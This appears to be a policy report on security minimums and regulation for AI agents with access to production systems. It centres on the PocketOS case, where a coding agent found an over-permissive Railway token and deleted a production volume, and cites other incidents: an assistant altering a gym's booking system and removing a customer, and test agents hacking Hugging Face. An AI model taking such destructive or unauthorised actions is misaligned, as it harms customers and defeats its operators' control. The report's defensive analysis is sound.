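Until November 2026, only the person who created a Railway workspace token could see or revoke it. Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that administrators can now see every workspace token, who created it and when, and revoke any they no longer need. The list would help a company find forgotten tokens, but it shows who created each token, not which agent is using it.

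### Short-lived credentials

> No credential within the agent's reach works for more than an hour, or after the agent's task has ended.

An appendix to the guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The one-hour limit is arbitrary, but it makes the rule testable. A tester can copy a token, wait an hour and try to use it. The provider has to issue expiring tokens, and the customer has to remove the permanent secrets.

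Short-lived tokens would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the token in the file would have expired long before the agent found it. They would not stop an agent from running a DROP command while it has valid access. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a token that lasts one minute is valid for long enough.

Overnight jobs are a problem because they may outlast the token. The harness can renew it while the task is running, and NIST points out that established standards such as OAuth already support short-lived access. But if the agent can renew the token, so can an attacker who has hijacked the agent. NIST also mentions a method that ties a token to a secret key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. That would stop a thief on another computer, but not an agent on the same laptop that can use the key.

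The October attack on Railway shows both the value and the limits of short-lived credentials. According to Cooper and colleagues, the attacker exploited a flaw at 07:28 on 20 October and obtained a credential that Railway's build servers used. Railway revoked it ten hours later. A one-hour credential would have expired nine hours sooner, but the attacker could read files on the server that held it and might have been able to take its replacement. Before Railway revoked the credential, the attacker had copied the company's source code, which helped in finding other ways in. The attacker eventually decrypted some customers' secrets in up to 1.85% of workspaces.

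### A permission check at every action

> The provider checks every request against the permissions in force at that moment. If an administrator withdraws a permission during a task, the next request that needs it fails.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that a central service decide whether to allow each request, rather than checking the agent only once when it starts. They recommend requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged request. They also recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges, since an agent that could do so would pass every later check.

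Checking every request would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's production volume. Railway's servers did check the deletion request, and the token permitted it. Similarly, a database checks whether a user may drop a schema and allows it if the user owns the schema. Checking helps only if permissions are narrow or the check also takes the task into account. A policy service like the one Tulshibagwale and Olivier propose could have refused to delete a production volume during a staging task, but PocketOS's agent bypassed every tool that might have called such a service.

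The servers also have to check what a credential is for. Cooper and colleagues explain that the stolen build credential should have authorised only completing builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it and let the attacker read records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets. So the test should include sending a credential to services that should reject it.

A central decision service adds delay, and if it fails, the provider must either block or allow every request. A small provider could reasonably use the service only for destructive operations and refuse those when it is unavailable. Ordinary permission checks, which every provider already needs, can cover all other operations.

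### Logs the agent cannot change

> A log outside the agent's reach records every request it makes, including refused ones, with the agent's identity, the credential, the operation, the resource and the time.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a scenario in which someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent has broad permission to write files, so it does both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. A tester can delete a spare volume, find the log entry recording the deletion, and try to erase that entry with each of the agent's credentials.

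Logs would not have prevented either loss, but they help a company discover a problem and limit it. Railway learned of the October attack from an automatic alert about unusual requests, six and a half hours after the attacker got in. Cooper and colleagues used build logs to reconstruct what the attacker had requested. After a DROP, the provider's API log would not help because the command went directly to the database. The customer needs the database's own log, stored where the agent's login can't alter it.

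The agencies acknowledge that agents produce enormous and repetitive logs, mostly because of their long reasoning, but still recommend monitoring that reasoning. A better minimum requirement would cover only records of requests to live systems. Those records are short and show what the agent did rather than how it explained itself. They can still contain passwords or customers' details, which the provider should remove before storing the records.

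### Reversible deletion

> Customers can restore production data for seven days after it is lost, however it was lost. No credential within the agent's reach can shorten that period, and the protection is on by default.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) introduced a 48-hour undo period for volumes, saying that a single request shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database. This would have let PocketOS restore its volume on the Friday of the deletion, though the company would still have been offline for a while. A seven-day period would also protect a company that doesn't notice a deletion until after a weekend.

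To cover a DROP, the provider needs a record of changes inside the database. Railway's point-in-time recovery, which it announced for Postgres on 15 May, keeps this record if the customer has switched it on beforehand. According to Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery*, the customer chooses a moment just before the DROP, and Railway builds a copy of the database as it was then, alongside the damaged one. The customer then switches the application to the new database or copies the missing tables back into the old one. For MySQL, another common database program, the recovery reaches back only seven days.

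Both Railway customers who lost their tables apparently had no such protection. Even with the option on, the archive isn't fully safe from an agent, because after a restore the new database's settings contain a credential that can also write to the original's archive. Railway offers no read-only alternative.

The cost is modest at Railway's prices. The company estimates that a busy database produces a few gigabytes of compressed changes a day. At three gigabytes a day, storing four weeks of changes would cost about $1.26 a month, not counting full copies and upload charges. An idle database would cost almost nothing. A small provider could include this cost in the price of a paid database, or let customers turn the option off after a clear warning.

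Some customers need to erase data immediately, for example when someone exercises a legal right to have their data erased. The provider can offer permanent erasure as a separate operation that requires a person's confirmation. Most automated scripts wouldn't need it, because they could delete data as they do now and ignore the copy that remains for a week.

### Tiers by consequence

Applying all ten requirements to every agent would be excessive. For example, an agent that summarises error messages doesn't need a person to approve its work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. They also insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action.

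An agent with read-only access can leak data but can't delete it. It needs its own identity, short-lived and limited credentials, and a log of its actions. It should not be able to read passwords or tokens. dimau found that Railway offers no ordinary read-only token, which makes even this tier awkward to set up there.

For reversible changes, the customer also needs an undo period, a separate backup and a restore that somebody has timed. With those in place, the agent can work without asking permission each time. If it makes a mistake, the customer loses some hours of work and perhaps some sales.

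Irreversible changes need a person's confirmation on the provider's side, or the customer can withhold permission for them. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes a week, two of which are irreversible. A person asked to confirm only those two is far more likely to read the requests than a person asked to confirm all 100.

The tier depends on the protections in place, so customers can't assign it by looking at the command alone. A DROP is reversible only if the database has point-in-time recovery. Deleting a Railway volume is reversible for 48 hours, but wiping one is not. Names can also mislead, as with the Prisma command "migrate diff", which emptied two databases but sounds as though it only compares things. Restoring a database also doesn't take back an email or a payment that the agent sent in the meantime.

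Assigning the tier by the worst action an agent's credentials permit is safer than assigning it by the agent's task. PocketOS's agent belonged in the highest tier from the start because it could reach a token that allowed it to delete every volume in the account, with no undo period at the time. Judged by its task, a routine job in staging, it would have seemed to belong in the middle tier.

### Responsible parties and tests

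| Requirement | Responsible party | Test | Would it have stopped the PocketOS deletion? | Would it stop a DROP by an agent with valid access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by a person | Infrastructure provider | Request a permanent deletion, then try to approve it with everything the agent can reach | Yes, if the person reads the request | No |
| Limited tokens | Provider offers them, customer uses them | Try to delete a spare volume with a token for managing domains | Yes, if no stronger token is in reach | Only with a limited database user |
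| Separate backups | Customer, unless the provider sells them | Delete a disposable project, then restore from the remaining copy | No, but limits the loss to a day | No, but limits the loss to a day |
| Recovery commitments | Provider | Time a restore and compare it with the published figure | No | No |
| Enforcement outside the prompt | Agent vendor and provider | Remove the safety instructions, write the model's output by hand and attempt the deletion | Yes, if the sandbox blocks Railway's API | Only through database permissions |
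| Distinct identity | Customer, with the provider's support | Have the agent and its user each rename a service, then read the log | No | No |
| Short-lived credentials | Provider issues them, customer removes old ones | Copy a token, wait an hour and use it | Probably | No |
| Check at every action | Provider | Withdraw a permission during a task and repeat the request | No | No |
| Protected logs | Provider, and customer for the database's log | Delete a spare volume, find the entry and try to erase it | No | No |
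| Reversible deletion | Provider | Delete a volume, wipe another and drop a schema in a third, then restore all three six days later | No, but the data is recoverable | No, but the data is recoverable if the protection covers database commands |

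## What guidance and law require now

No law in the United States or the European Union lists what a company must do before it lets an AI agent change a production database. Most government publications about agents only give advice. Broader rules on software products, cloud services, banks and personal data are binding, but they cover an agent only when the agent, its host or the data falls into one of those categories.

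### Guidance nobody has to follow

The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published their guidance on 1 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. The guidance addresses companies that develop, sell and operate agents, but it is not legally binding.

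The agencies want organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. Until security standards and tests for agents mature, they recommend planning for unexpected behaviour and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In a blog post summarising the guidance, reprinted by New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a co-author, adds that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment". Many organisations have already moved beyond low-risk tasks. When it announced the guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) said that agents are increasingly part of "mission-critical environments".

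The National Cyber Security Centre's rule never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems is much more relevant to the PocketOS case than its advice about low-risk tasks. That advice would hardly have alerted PocketOS to the danger, because its agent was doing a routine job in staging.

ABC News reported that in an Australian incident in August, an AI assistant asked to book gym classes altered the gym's booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded the next day by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to approve their actions. Booking a gym class is a low-risk task, so the first part of that advice probably would not have prevented the incident. The agency also told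 companies that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly, which is more useful advice for the gym.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is also voluntary. Under it, organisations should restrict in advance which tools and data an agent can use, make named people accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

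Three central bodies in China, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a policy on agents on 8 May, a week after the Five Eyes guidance. According to Crowell & Moring, the policy sets out safety principles while promoting rapid adoption, in support of a national plan to reach 90% AI integration in key industries by 2030. The firm describes no penalties, so the policy appears to set a direction rather than rules that a company could be fined for breaking.

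Voluntary guidance can still matter in a lawsuit, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what government agencies were recommending at the time. This is presumably why Crowell & Moring advise companies to build a "defensible record" of the risks they considered. But a court would consider the guidance only after an accident, and only if someone sues and the contract lets them recover damages.

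### NIST's unfinished work

NIST's standards are voluntary for private companies, although many follow them and federal agencies must apply some. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked the public how to secure agents. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reports that CAISI asked which threats are unique to agents, how well existing security practices apply to agents, and how to constrain and monitor them in use. The request covered both hijacking and accidents that involve no attacker. CAISI said it would use the answers for voluntary guidelines.

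The centre launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. It promised in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols and advance research into agent security and identity. The announcement sets no requirements for agents. NIST wants people to adopt agents widely and with confidence, and agents to act securely for their users and work smoothly with other systems. It also wants the United States to keep its technological lead. A strict minimum standard would help security but could slow adoption.

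NIST's work on agent identity has moved slowly since its February concept paper, which said NIST was "considering" a demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The listing for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and calls the demonstration "planned". However, the project's own page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments, invites more, and says that feedback will help decide whether a demonstration is the right approach. NIST has not yet published a draft project description.

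The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments to use this term in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Older documents still use the old term, so a search for federal guidance on agents now has to include both. The new term does not mean that a document covers more powerful systems.

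Control overlays are the part of NIST's work most likely to become binding. NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. So far NIST has released only an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that produces forecasts or scores, in January. Finished overlays for agents would give federal agencies a concrete list of controls, but private companies like PocketOS would not have to follow it.

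In November, NIST published a draft of Special Publication 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks on AI systems, defines terms and describes ways to reduce the damage. NIST (2026) says that this edition focuses on agents. A shared vocabulary will help whoever writes the next standard, but the draft sets no requirements that a company could be tested against. It is also about attacks, and the PocketOS incident did not involve one.

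Two other recent federal documents are less relevant than their titles suggest. One of them, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it says they may also suit companies that deploy them. The PocketOS deletion fits well with its definition of a "control incident", in which an agent breaks its operator's rules or security measures by taking significant actions nobody instructed. One of the voluntary practices is to notify the government of such incidents.

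CISA's alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), concerns criminals who use agents to break into networks. CISA had responded to numerous such break-ins at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The alert recommends familiar defences, including least privilege and logs that attackers cannot alter. These would also limit the damage a company's own agent could do, but the alert sets no rules for using one.

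### A finished European standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has gone further than NIST. Its standard EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says it applies to agents. The standard grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025, and it covers AI systems from design to retirement.

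A company has to meet EN 304 223 only if it has promised to, usually in a contract. If an agent vendor breaks that promise, the customer can claim breach of contract, subject to any cap on liability. This makes the standard useful to a large buyer that wants something more specific than "reasonable security" in its terms.

The standard covers AI systems, which limits its use in a case like PocketOS's. Anysphere sells an AI system, but Railway's API is an ordinary programming interface that carries out requests from people, scripts and agents alike. A host does not become the maker of an AI system because a customer's agent sends it a command. Requirements for limited tokens and an undo period would have helped PocketOS most, but they concern products like Railway's, which AI standards mostly leave out.

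### Conditions in government contracts

The US procurement proposals closest to agents were still unfinished when Crowell & Moring reviewed them in May 2026. The Department of Defense had signalled that it would adopt mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, which would apply only to its suppliers. Congress had told the department to draw these requirements from existing security documents to the "maximum extent feasible", so the Five Eyes guidance could shape them.

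The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies buy through, was considering a more specific clause. It would require contractors supplying AI to keep all relevant logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. That would help investigators, but it would apply only after an incident, and Crowell & Moring's summary mentions no limit on what an agent may delete.

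Contract conditions are more enforceable than most guidance. A supplier that breaks one can lose the contract. If it knowingly tells the government that it complies when it doesn't, the False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its loss, plus penalties. An agent vendor with federal customers therefore has good reason to check its security claims before making them, and it may well sell the same product to other customers.

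Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, expects NIST's work on agents to spread in a similar way, because NIST's frameworks often influence what buyers demand and what financial supervisors expect, even though they are not binding. This is plausible, given how widely companies already use NIST's earlier frameworks, but NIST would first have to finish some of its work on agents.

### Bills in Congress and the states

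At least two bills before Congress concern agents specifically. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) connects the bill to a series of incidents over the summer in which agents being tested took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's system hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

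The bill would give NIST a year after enactment to publish standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. According to Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), these would explain how an organisation can:

- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems
- verify who built and operates each one
- detect an agent that exceeds its approved limits
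- revoke its access at any time

Axios also mentions tamper-proof logs of what agents do. The inventory of agents would be a large job. Crowell & Moring cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years.

Axios describes these standards as voluntary for most organisations, with pressure on federal contractors bidding for new work. Gottheimer's office is firmer, saying the bill "requires" contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Under either description, the bill would not bind PocketOS unless it sold its software to the government.

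The bill also focuses on identifying which agents exist and who is behind them. That would have done little for PocketOS, which already knew which agent it was running and who had made it. The power to revoke access would not have helped much either, because nine seconds was too little time to use it. Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in its emphasis on identity. Infoblox, which sells services based on the internet's domain name system (DNS), praises the bill for promoting DNS-based ways of finding agents. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, wants open standards for identifying which agent is acting and who stands behind it.

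The one-page draft summary of Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act*, 2026) is mostly about competition. The bill would guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms so that small companies' agents could compete with those of the biggest companies. In return, agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents and act quickly against those that betray their users. Axios says the bill would create independent bodies to vet vendors' security practices, but the draft summary doesn't mention them.

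Registration might push vendors toward better safeguards, but the summary focuses on consumer agents that shop, book travel and manage email. A duty of loyalty also doesn't address PocketOS's problem, because its agent made a bad guess while trying to finish the job, and nothing suggests that it was disloyal.

A third bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. That power would apply to a whole model, which makes it far too broad a remedy for an access token with poorly restricted permissions.

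None of these bills is law, and Axios reports that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. In the week the Stop Rogue AI Act became public, US officials urged other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

The states have passed more AI laws, but apparently none covers agents' access to live systems. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed four enacted measures on developers and deployers as of 3 August, two from New York and one each from Illinois and Virginia. Their titles refer to the safety and transparency of AI models and to independent organisations that verify AI. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) finds that state lawmakers have concentrated on chatbots, children and high-risk uses.

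### EU rules for software and AI products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law most likely to change how vendors build coding agents. It covers "products with digital elements", which include software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Cursor's desktop program fits that description. The act also covers processing on a manufacturer's own servers if the product needs it to work, so it would still apply if Anysphere moved a safeguard from the customer's laptop to its own servers.

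Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe security incidents affecting their products, giving a first warning within 24 hours. Under the main requirements, which apply from 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess their products' security risks, ship them with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorised access, limit the effect of incidents and supply security updates. The maximum fine for breaking these requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

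"Secure by default" could matter a great deal for coding agents, because a regulator might reasonably ask whether a product meets that description if it can read every token on a laptop until the user changes a setting. The act doesn't answer that question. European bodies are writing accompanying technical standards that will supply much of the detail, and a vendor that follows them will normally be able to presume that it complies.

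It is harder to say whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers Railway's API. Cloud services mostly fall outside the act because another law covers them. But Railway also gives customers a command-line program that is useless without the API. Under a literal reading, the API might therefore count as remote processing that belongs to the program. It would be strange if a host's obligations depended on whether it offered a small downloadable tool, and a company should not rely on this reading until a regulator or court adopts it.

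Even if the act covered the API, much of its language concerns *unauthorised* access, and the request that deleted PocketOS's database carried a valid token. A host could argue, as Abdelwahab in effect did, that its servers did what an authorised user asked. The best counterargument would be that creating a token with unlimited permissions without warning the customer is an insecure default.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the act classifies as high-risk to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. They must cope with errors and faults, possibly through backups or fail-safe plans, and resist attempts to manipulate them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

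The act classifies systems by their purpose, not by how independently they act, so Crowell & Moring's statement, made in passing, that it classifies "high-autonomy agents" as high-risk is misleading. The act's high-risk list includes AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a person approves every step, while one that repairs a booking website normally isn't, however little supervision it has.

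The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its high-risk rules. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay does not affect ordinary coding agents, because Article 15 would not have applied to them anyway.

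### Rules for hosts, banks and personal data

Cloud hosts in the EU come under the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law for important services. It generally exempts small companies, but it can apply to an American host that offers its services in Europe. A 2024 regulation sets out the NIS2 requirements for cloud providers and several other digital businesses. They must follow the principle of least privilege when granting access, keep backups outside the protected system's network, control access to those backups and regularly test that they can be restored. Fines for the largest providers can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

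These binding rules come closest to the requirement for separate backups, but they were written to keep the provider running and probably do not require it to help customers recover from their own mistakes. Railway's off-site disaster backups might satisfy them. PocketOS's problem was that it could not see or restore those copies itself, and a host can probably meet the rules without letting customers do either.

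Financial firms in the EU have stricter obligations under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers banks, insurers, payment companies and many others. They must keep backups and, when restoring data on their own systems, use systems separate from the ones that failed. DORA also prescribes terms for their contracts with technology suppliers, a category broad enough to include database hosts and coding agent vendors.

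If the supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and must require the supplier to have contingency plans and test them. A bank can therefore insist on something close to the testing rights that Anysphere's standard terms deny ordinary customers, and a vendor that refuses will lose the bank's business. The penalties for a non-compliant contract fall mainly on the financial firm, although European supervisors also oversee suppliers they have designated as critical to the financial system.

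The law with the widest reach is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles personal data in the EU. It requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including the ability to restore personal data in a "timely manner" after an incident. Accidental destruction of personal data counts as a breach, whether an AI agent, an employee or a fire caused it.

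Companies that process data for others have to meet the security requirement too. Companies that break it can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and people harmed can claim compensation. The UK has kept a very similar law. The requirement's weakness is that it is vague. What counts as appropriate depends on cost, risk and the state of the art, so a company often can't be sure it complied until after an accident.

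The United States has nothing as general. The closest equivalent covers only health care, where federal privacy rules require hospitals, insurers and their contractors to keep retrievable exact copies of electronic patient records. If PocketOS had managed clinic appointments instead of car rentals, its lack of a recent backup outside Railway could have violated these rules. Since 2017, China's general Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to back up important data and keep network logs for at least six months, whether or not they use AI agents.

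### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must comply | Does it cover an agent acting on a live system? | Status in December 2026 | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Nobody | Yes | Published 1 May 2026 | None directly |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody | Yes | Published January 2026 | None directly |
| China's policy on agents | No specific duty on companies described | Yes, as principles | Published 8 May 2026 | No penalty described |
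| NIST's agent identity project | Nobody | Yes | Collecting comments | None |
| NIST's overlays for agents | Federal agencies, once finished | Yes | Proposed | None yet |
| NIST's draft SP 2400-102 | Nobody | Only attacks on it | Comments due 18 December | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Companies that promise to meet it | Yes, but not the host's API | Published | A claim under the contract |
| General Services Administration clause | Federal contractors supplying AI | Only the evidence after an incident | Proposed as of May 2026 | Contract remedies |
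| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors | Yes | Introduced in the House | None unless enacted |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software sold in the EU | Coding agents yes, hosts mostly no | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI | Only for listed uses | Postponement to December 2027 or August 2028 agreed | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
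| NIS2 | Mainly medium and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud hosts | Covers the host's systems, whoever sends the request | In force | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| DORA | Financial firms, and through them their suppliers | Yes, if a financial firm uses it | In force since January 2025 | Action by financial supervisors |
| GDPR | Organisations handling personal data | Yes, if it can affect personal data | In force since May 2018 | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, and compensation |
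| US health privacy rules | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | Yes, if it can affect patient records | In force | Civil penalties |

### PocketOS's failures under binding law

If PocketOS had been a German company serving German car rental firms, the GDPR would have covered its data loss in April 2026, because bookings contain names and contact details. The rental firms would have been primarily responsible for their customers' data, which PocketOS processed for them and Railway stored for PocketOS. The newest usable backup was three months old and the bookings were unavailable for a weekend, which would have been hard to defend as timely restoration. A renter who could show that the missing booking had cost her money might have had a claim.

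It is less clear whether Railway broke any rule when its ordinary backups were lost along with the volume. NIS2's rules on separate copies might have applied if Railway was large enough, but Railway could have argued that its disaster backups met them.

PocketOS's forgotten token had no expiry date and gave full access to the account, which would have counted against the company under the GDPR's general duty of security. A regulator could also have asked why Railway created such a token without a warning. Neither the GDPR nor NIS2 requires tokens to be limited to particular operations, so the outcome would have depended on what the regulator considered appropriate. The Cyber Resilience Act may eventually make the requirement clearer for products it covers, but its main requirements would not apply for another 20 months.

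Neither the missing undo period for API deletions nor the agent's decision to guess broke a specific rule. Article 15 would not have covered a coding agent, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets no limit on how often a vendor's agent may disobey an instruction. So even in Germany, the law would mainly have governed how quickly PocketOS could recover. No binding rule clearly required Railway to offer a token that could manage domains but not delete a database.

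## Whether minimum standards should be mandatory

A legal minimum standard could require hosts like Railway to offer safer tokens, but it is worth having only if the market won't supply the missing controls on its own. Economists have a standard explanation for why the market might not.

### The case for a mandate

The case for mandatory minimum standards rests on three claims. Buyers can't judge a product's security before they buy it. Sellers who invest in security therefore lose business to cheaper rivals. And much of the damage from a security failure falls on people who never chose the vendor.

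Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how buyers' ignorance can drive good products out of a market. Used-car sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. In one version of the model, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from zero upwards, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to some buyer. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. That is less than p whatever the price, so nobody buys a car, although selling any of them at a price between its value to the owner and its value to the buyer would have benefited both.

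The security engineer Ross Anderson applied this to software. In *Economics*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) recalls that in the 1990s people bought the $10 antivirus program rather than the $20 one because they could not tell which was better.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose a product with enforced controls is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 90 to supply, while one without them is worth 60 and costs 50. Half the sellers offer each kind, and buyers can't tell them apart. A buyer will pay at most the average value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. Sellers of the safer product would lose 10 on every sale, so they would leave the market, and buyers who noticed this would pay no more than 60.

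The safer sellers could stay only if buyers believed that at least 75% of products had enforced controls, because these sellers need 60 + 40q to be at least 90, where q is that share. Even then, any one of them could save 40 per sale by quietly dropping its controls, and the price would hardly move. As Akerlof puts it, the returns for good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the one that provides it.

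In this example, however, the buyers and sellers who remain may have lost nothing. Each sale of either product creates a gain of 10 (100 − 90 or 60 − 50), so if the remaining sellers can serve everyone, the total gain is the same as before. The case for a rule then depends on harm to other people. Suppose each product without controls also causes the buyer's customers an average loss of 15, and the safer product causes none. Each sale of the weaker product now leaves society 5 worse off (60 − 50 − 15), while each sale of the safer one still leaves it 10 better off. Telling buyers which product is safer wouldn't solve this problem, because their customers bear the loss.

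The rental firms that used PocketOS had chosen it, but they hadn't chosen Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. The people who came to collect cars on Saturday morning had probably never heard of any of the four. Economists call this kind of loss an externality. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore describe the economist Hal Varian's argument that a rational consumer might spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping her own disk, but is less likely to spend it to stop her computer from attacking Amazon's website. They conclude that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them doesn't bear the full cost of failure.

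### Objections to the argument

Buyers of agents and hosting know more than the used-car buyers in Akerlof's model. They can read about accidents, and well-known companies have reputations to lose. Railway added an undo period for API deletions within a week of the PocketOS deletion, faster than any legislature could have acted.

But this pressure depends on publicity. Railway made no such change when another customer lost a production volume the same way eleven days earlier. The pressure also works best on the flaw that made the news. Railway added the missing undo period but did not fix its tokens.

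A different objection is that sellers are as ignorant as buyers. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) makes this argument against Anderson and prefers to call security a "Market for Silver Bullets". It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Anderson and Moore partly agree, writing that security is in some cases worse than a lemons market because even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is.

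Both sides are right about different safeguards. Railway knows exactly what its tokens permit, so Akerlof's model fits the tokens well. But nobody knows precisely how often a classifier will miss a dangerous command in a customer's own work, so a law requiring vendors to state that rate would produce a rough estimate at best.

The claim that cheaper rivals undercut careful sellers is the weakest of the three when applied to the controls PocketOS needed. Enforced controls add 40 to a cost of 50 in the example, but the controls that would have protected PocketOS's data are cheap for a small database. Convenience is a more plausible reason for the missing controls than price. Anderson and Moore explain that software companies racing to dominate a market need to attract other developers, "for whom security gets in the way". A token with full permissions never produces a permission error, which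 makes it easier for a new customer to get started.

Companies also bear some of the harm done to third parties. Rental firms that lose their bookings can leave PocketOS, which gives PocketOS a reason to protect them. But PocketOS can pass little of that loss on to its suppliers, because standard contracts limit what a customer can recover.

Customers can also limit an agent's access themselves, and they know better than any vendor which of their databases matter. That is a good reason to leave backups to them, but it doesn't apply to tokens, since PocketOS could not use a kind of token that Railway didn't offer. Even customers with security departments find it hard to limit agents' access. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reports that security leaders are struggling to stop agents with too many privileges from causing unintended harm.

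The risk that a law would lock in poor practice is more serious. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* notes that the Five Eyes agencies admit methods for evaluating agents are still evolving. Forrester, a research firm, sees this gap as an opening for its own framework. A law passed in 2025 might well have required a person to approve every command. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so such a law would have made the weaker safeguard mandatory.

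The objection that mandatory standards will become outdated applies mainly to rules about supervising a model, because the best method changes every few months. Least privilege is decades old, and an access token that can't delete a database will still be useful whichever model the customer runs next year.

A mandate can also hurt buyers who don't need the protection. Suppose a hobbyist with a disposable project values both products at 60. She gains up to 10 by buying the cheaper one, but if the law bans it, the other costs at least 90 and she buys nothing. This is a reason to apply a mandate only to production systems, or to let customers switch a protection off after a clear warning.

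### The UK's ban on default passwords

In the 2010s many cameras, routers and other connected devices came with the same password on every unit, such as "admin", and attackers could take over thousands of them by trying it. The UK published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines in 2018, then made three of them law. According to OPSS's *Regulations*, guidance from the UK's product safety regulator, the law bans universal default and easily guessable passwords. Manufacturers must also publish how to report a security problem and how long they will supply security updates.

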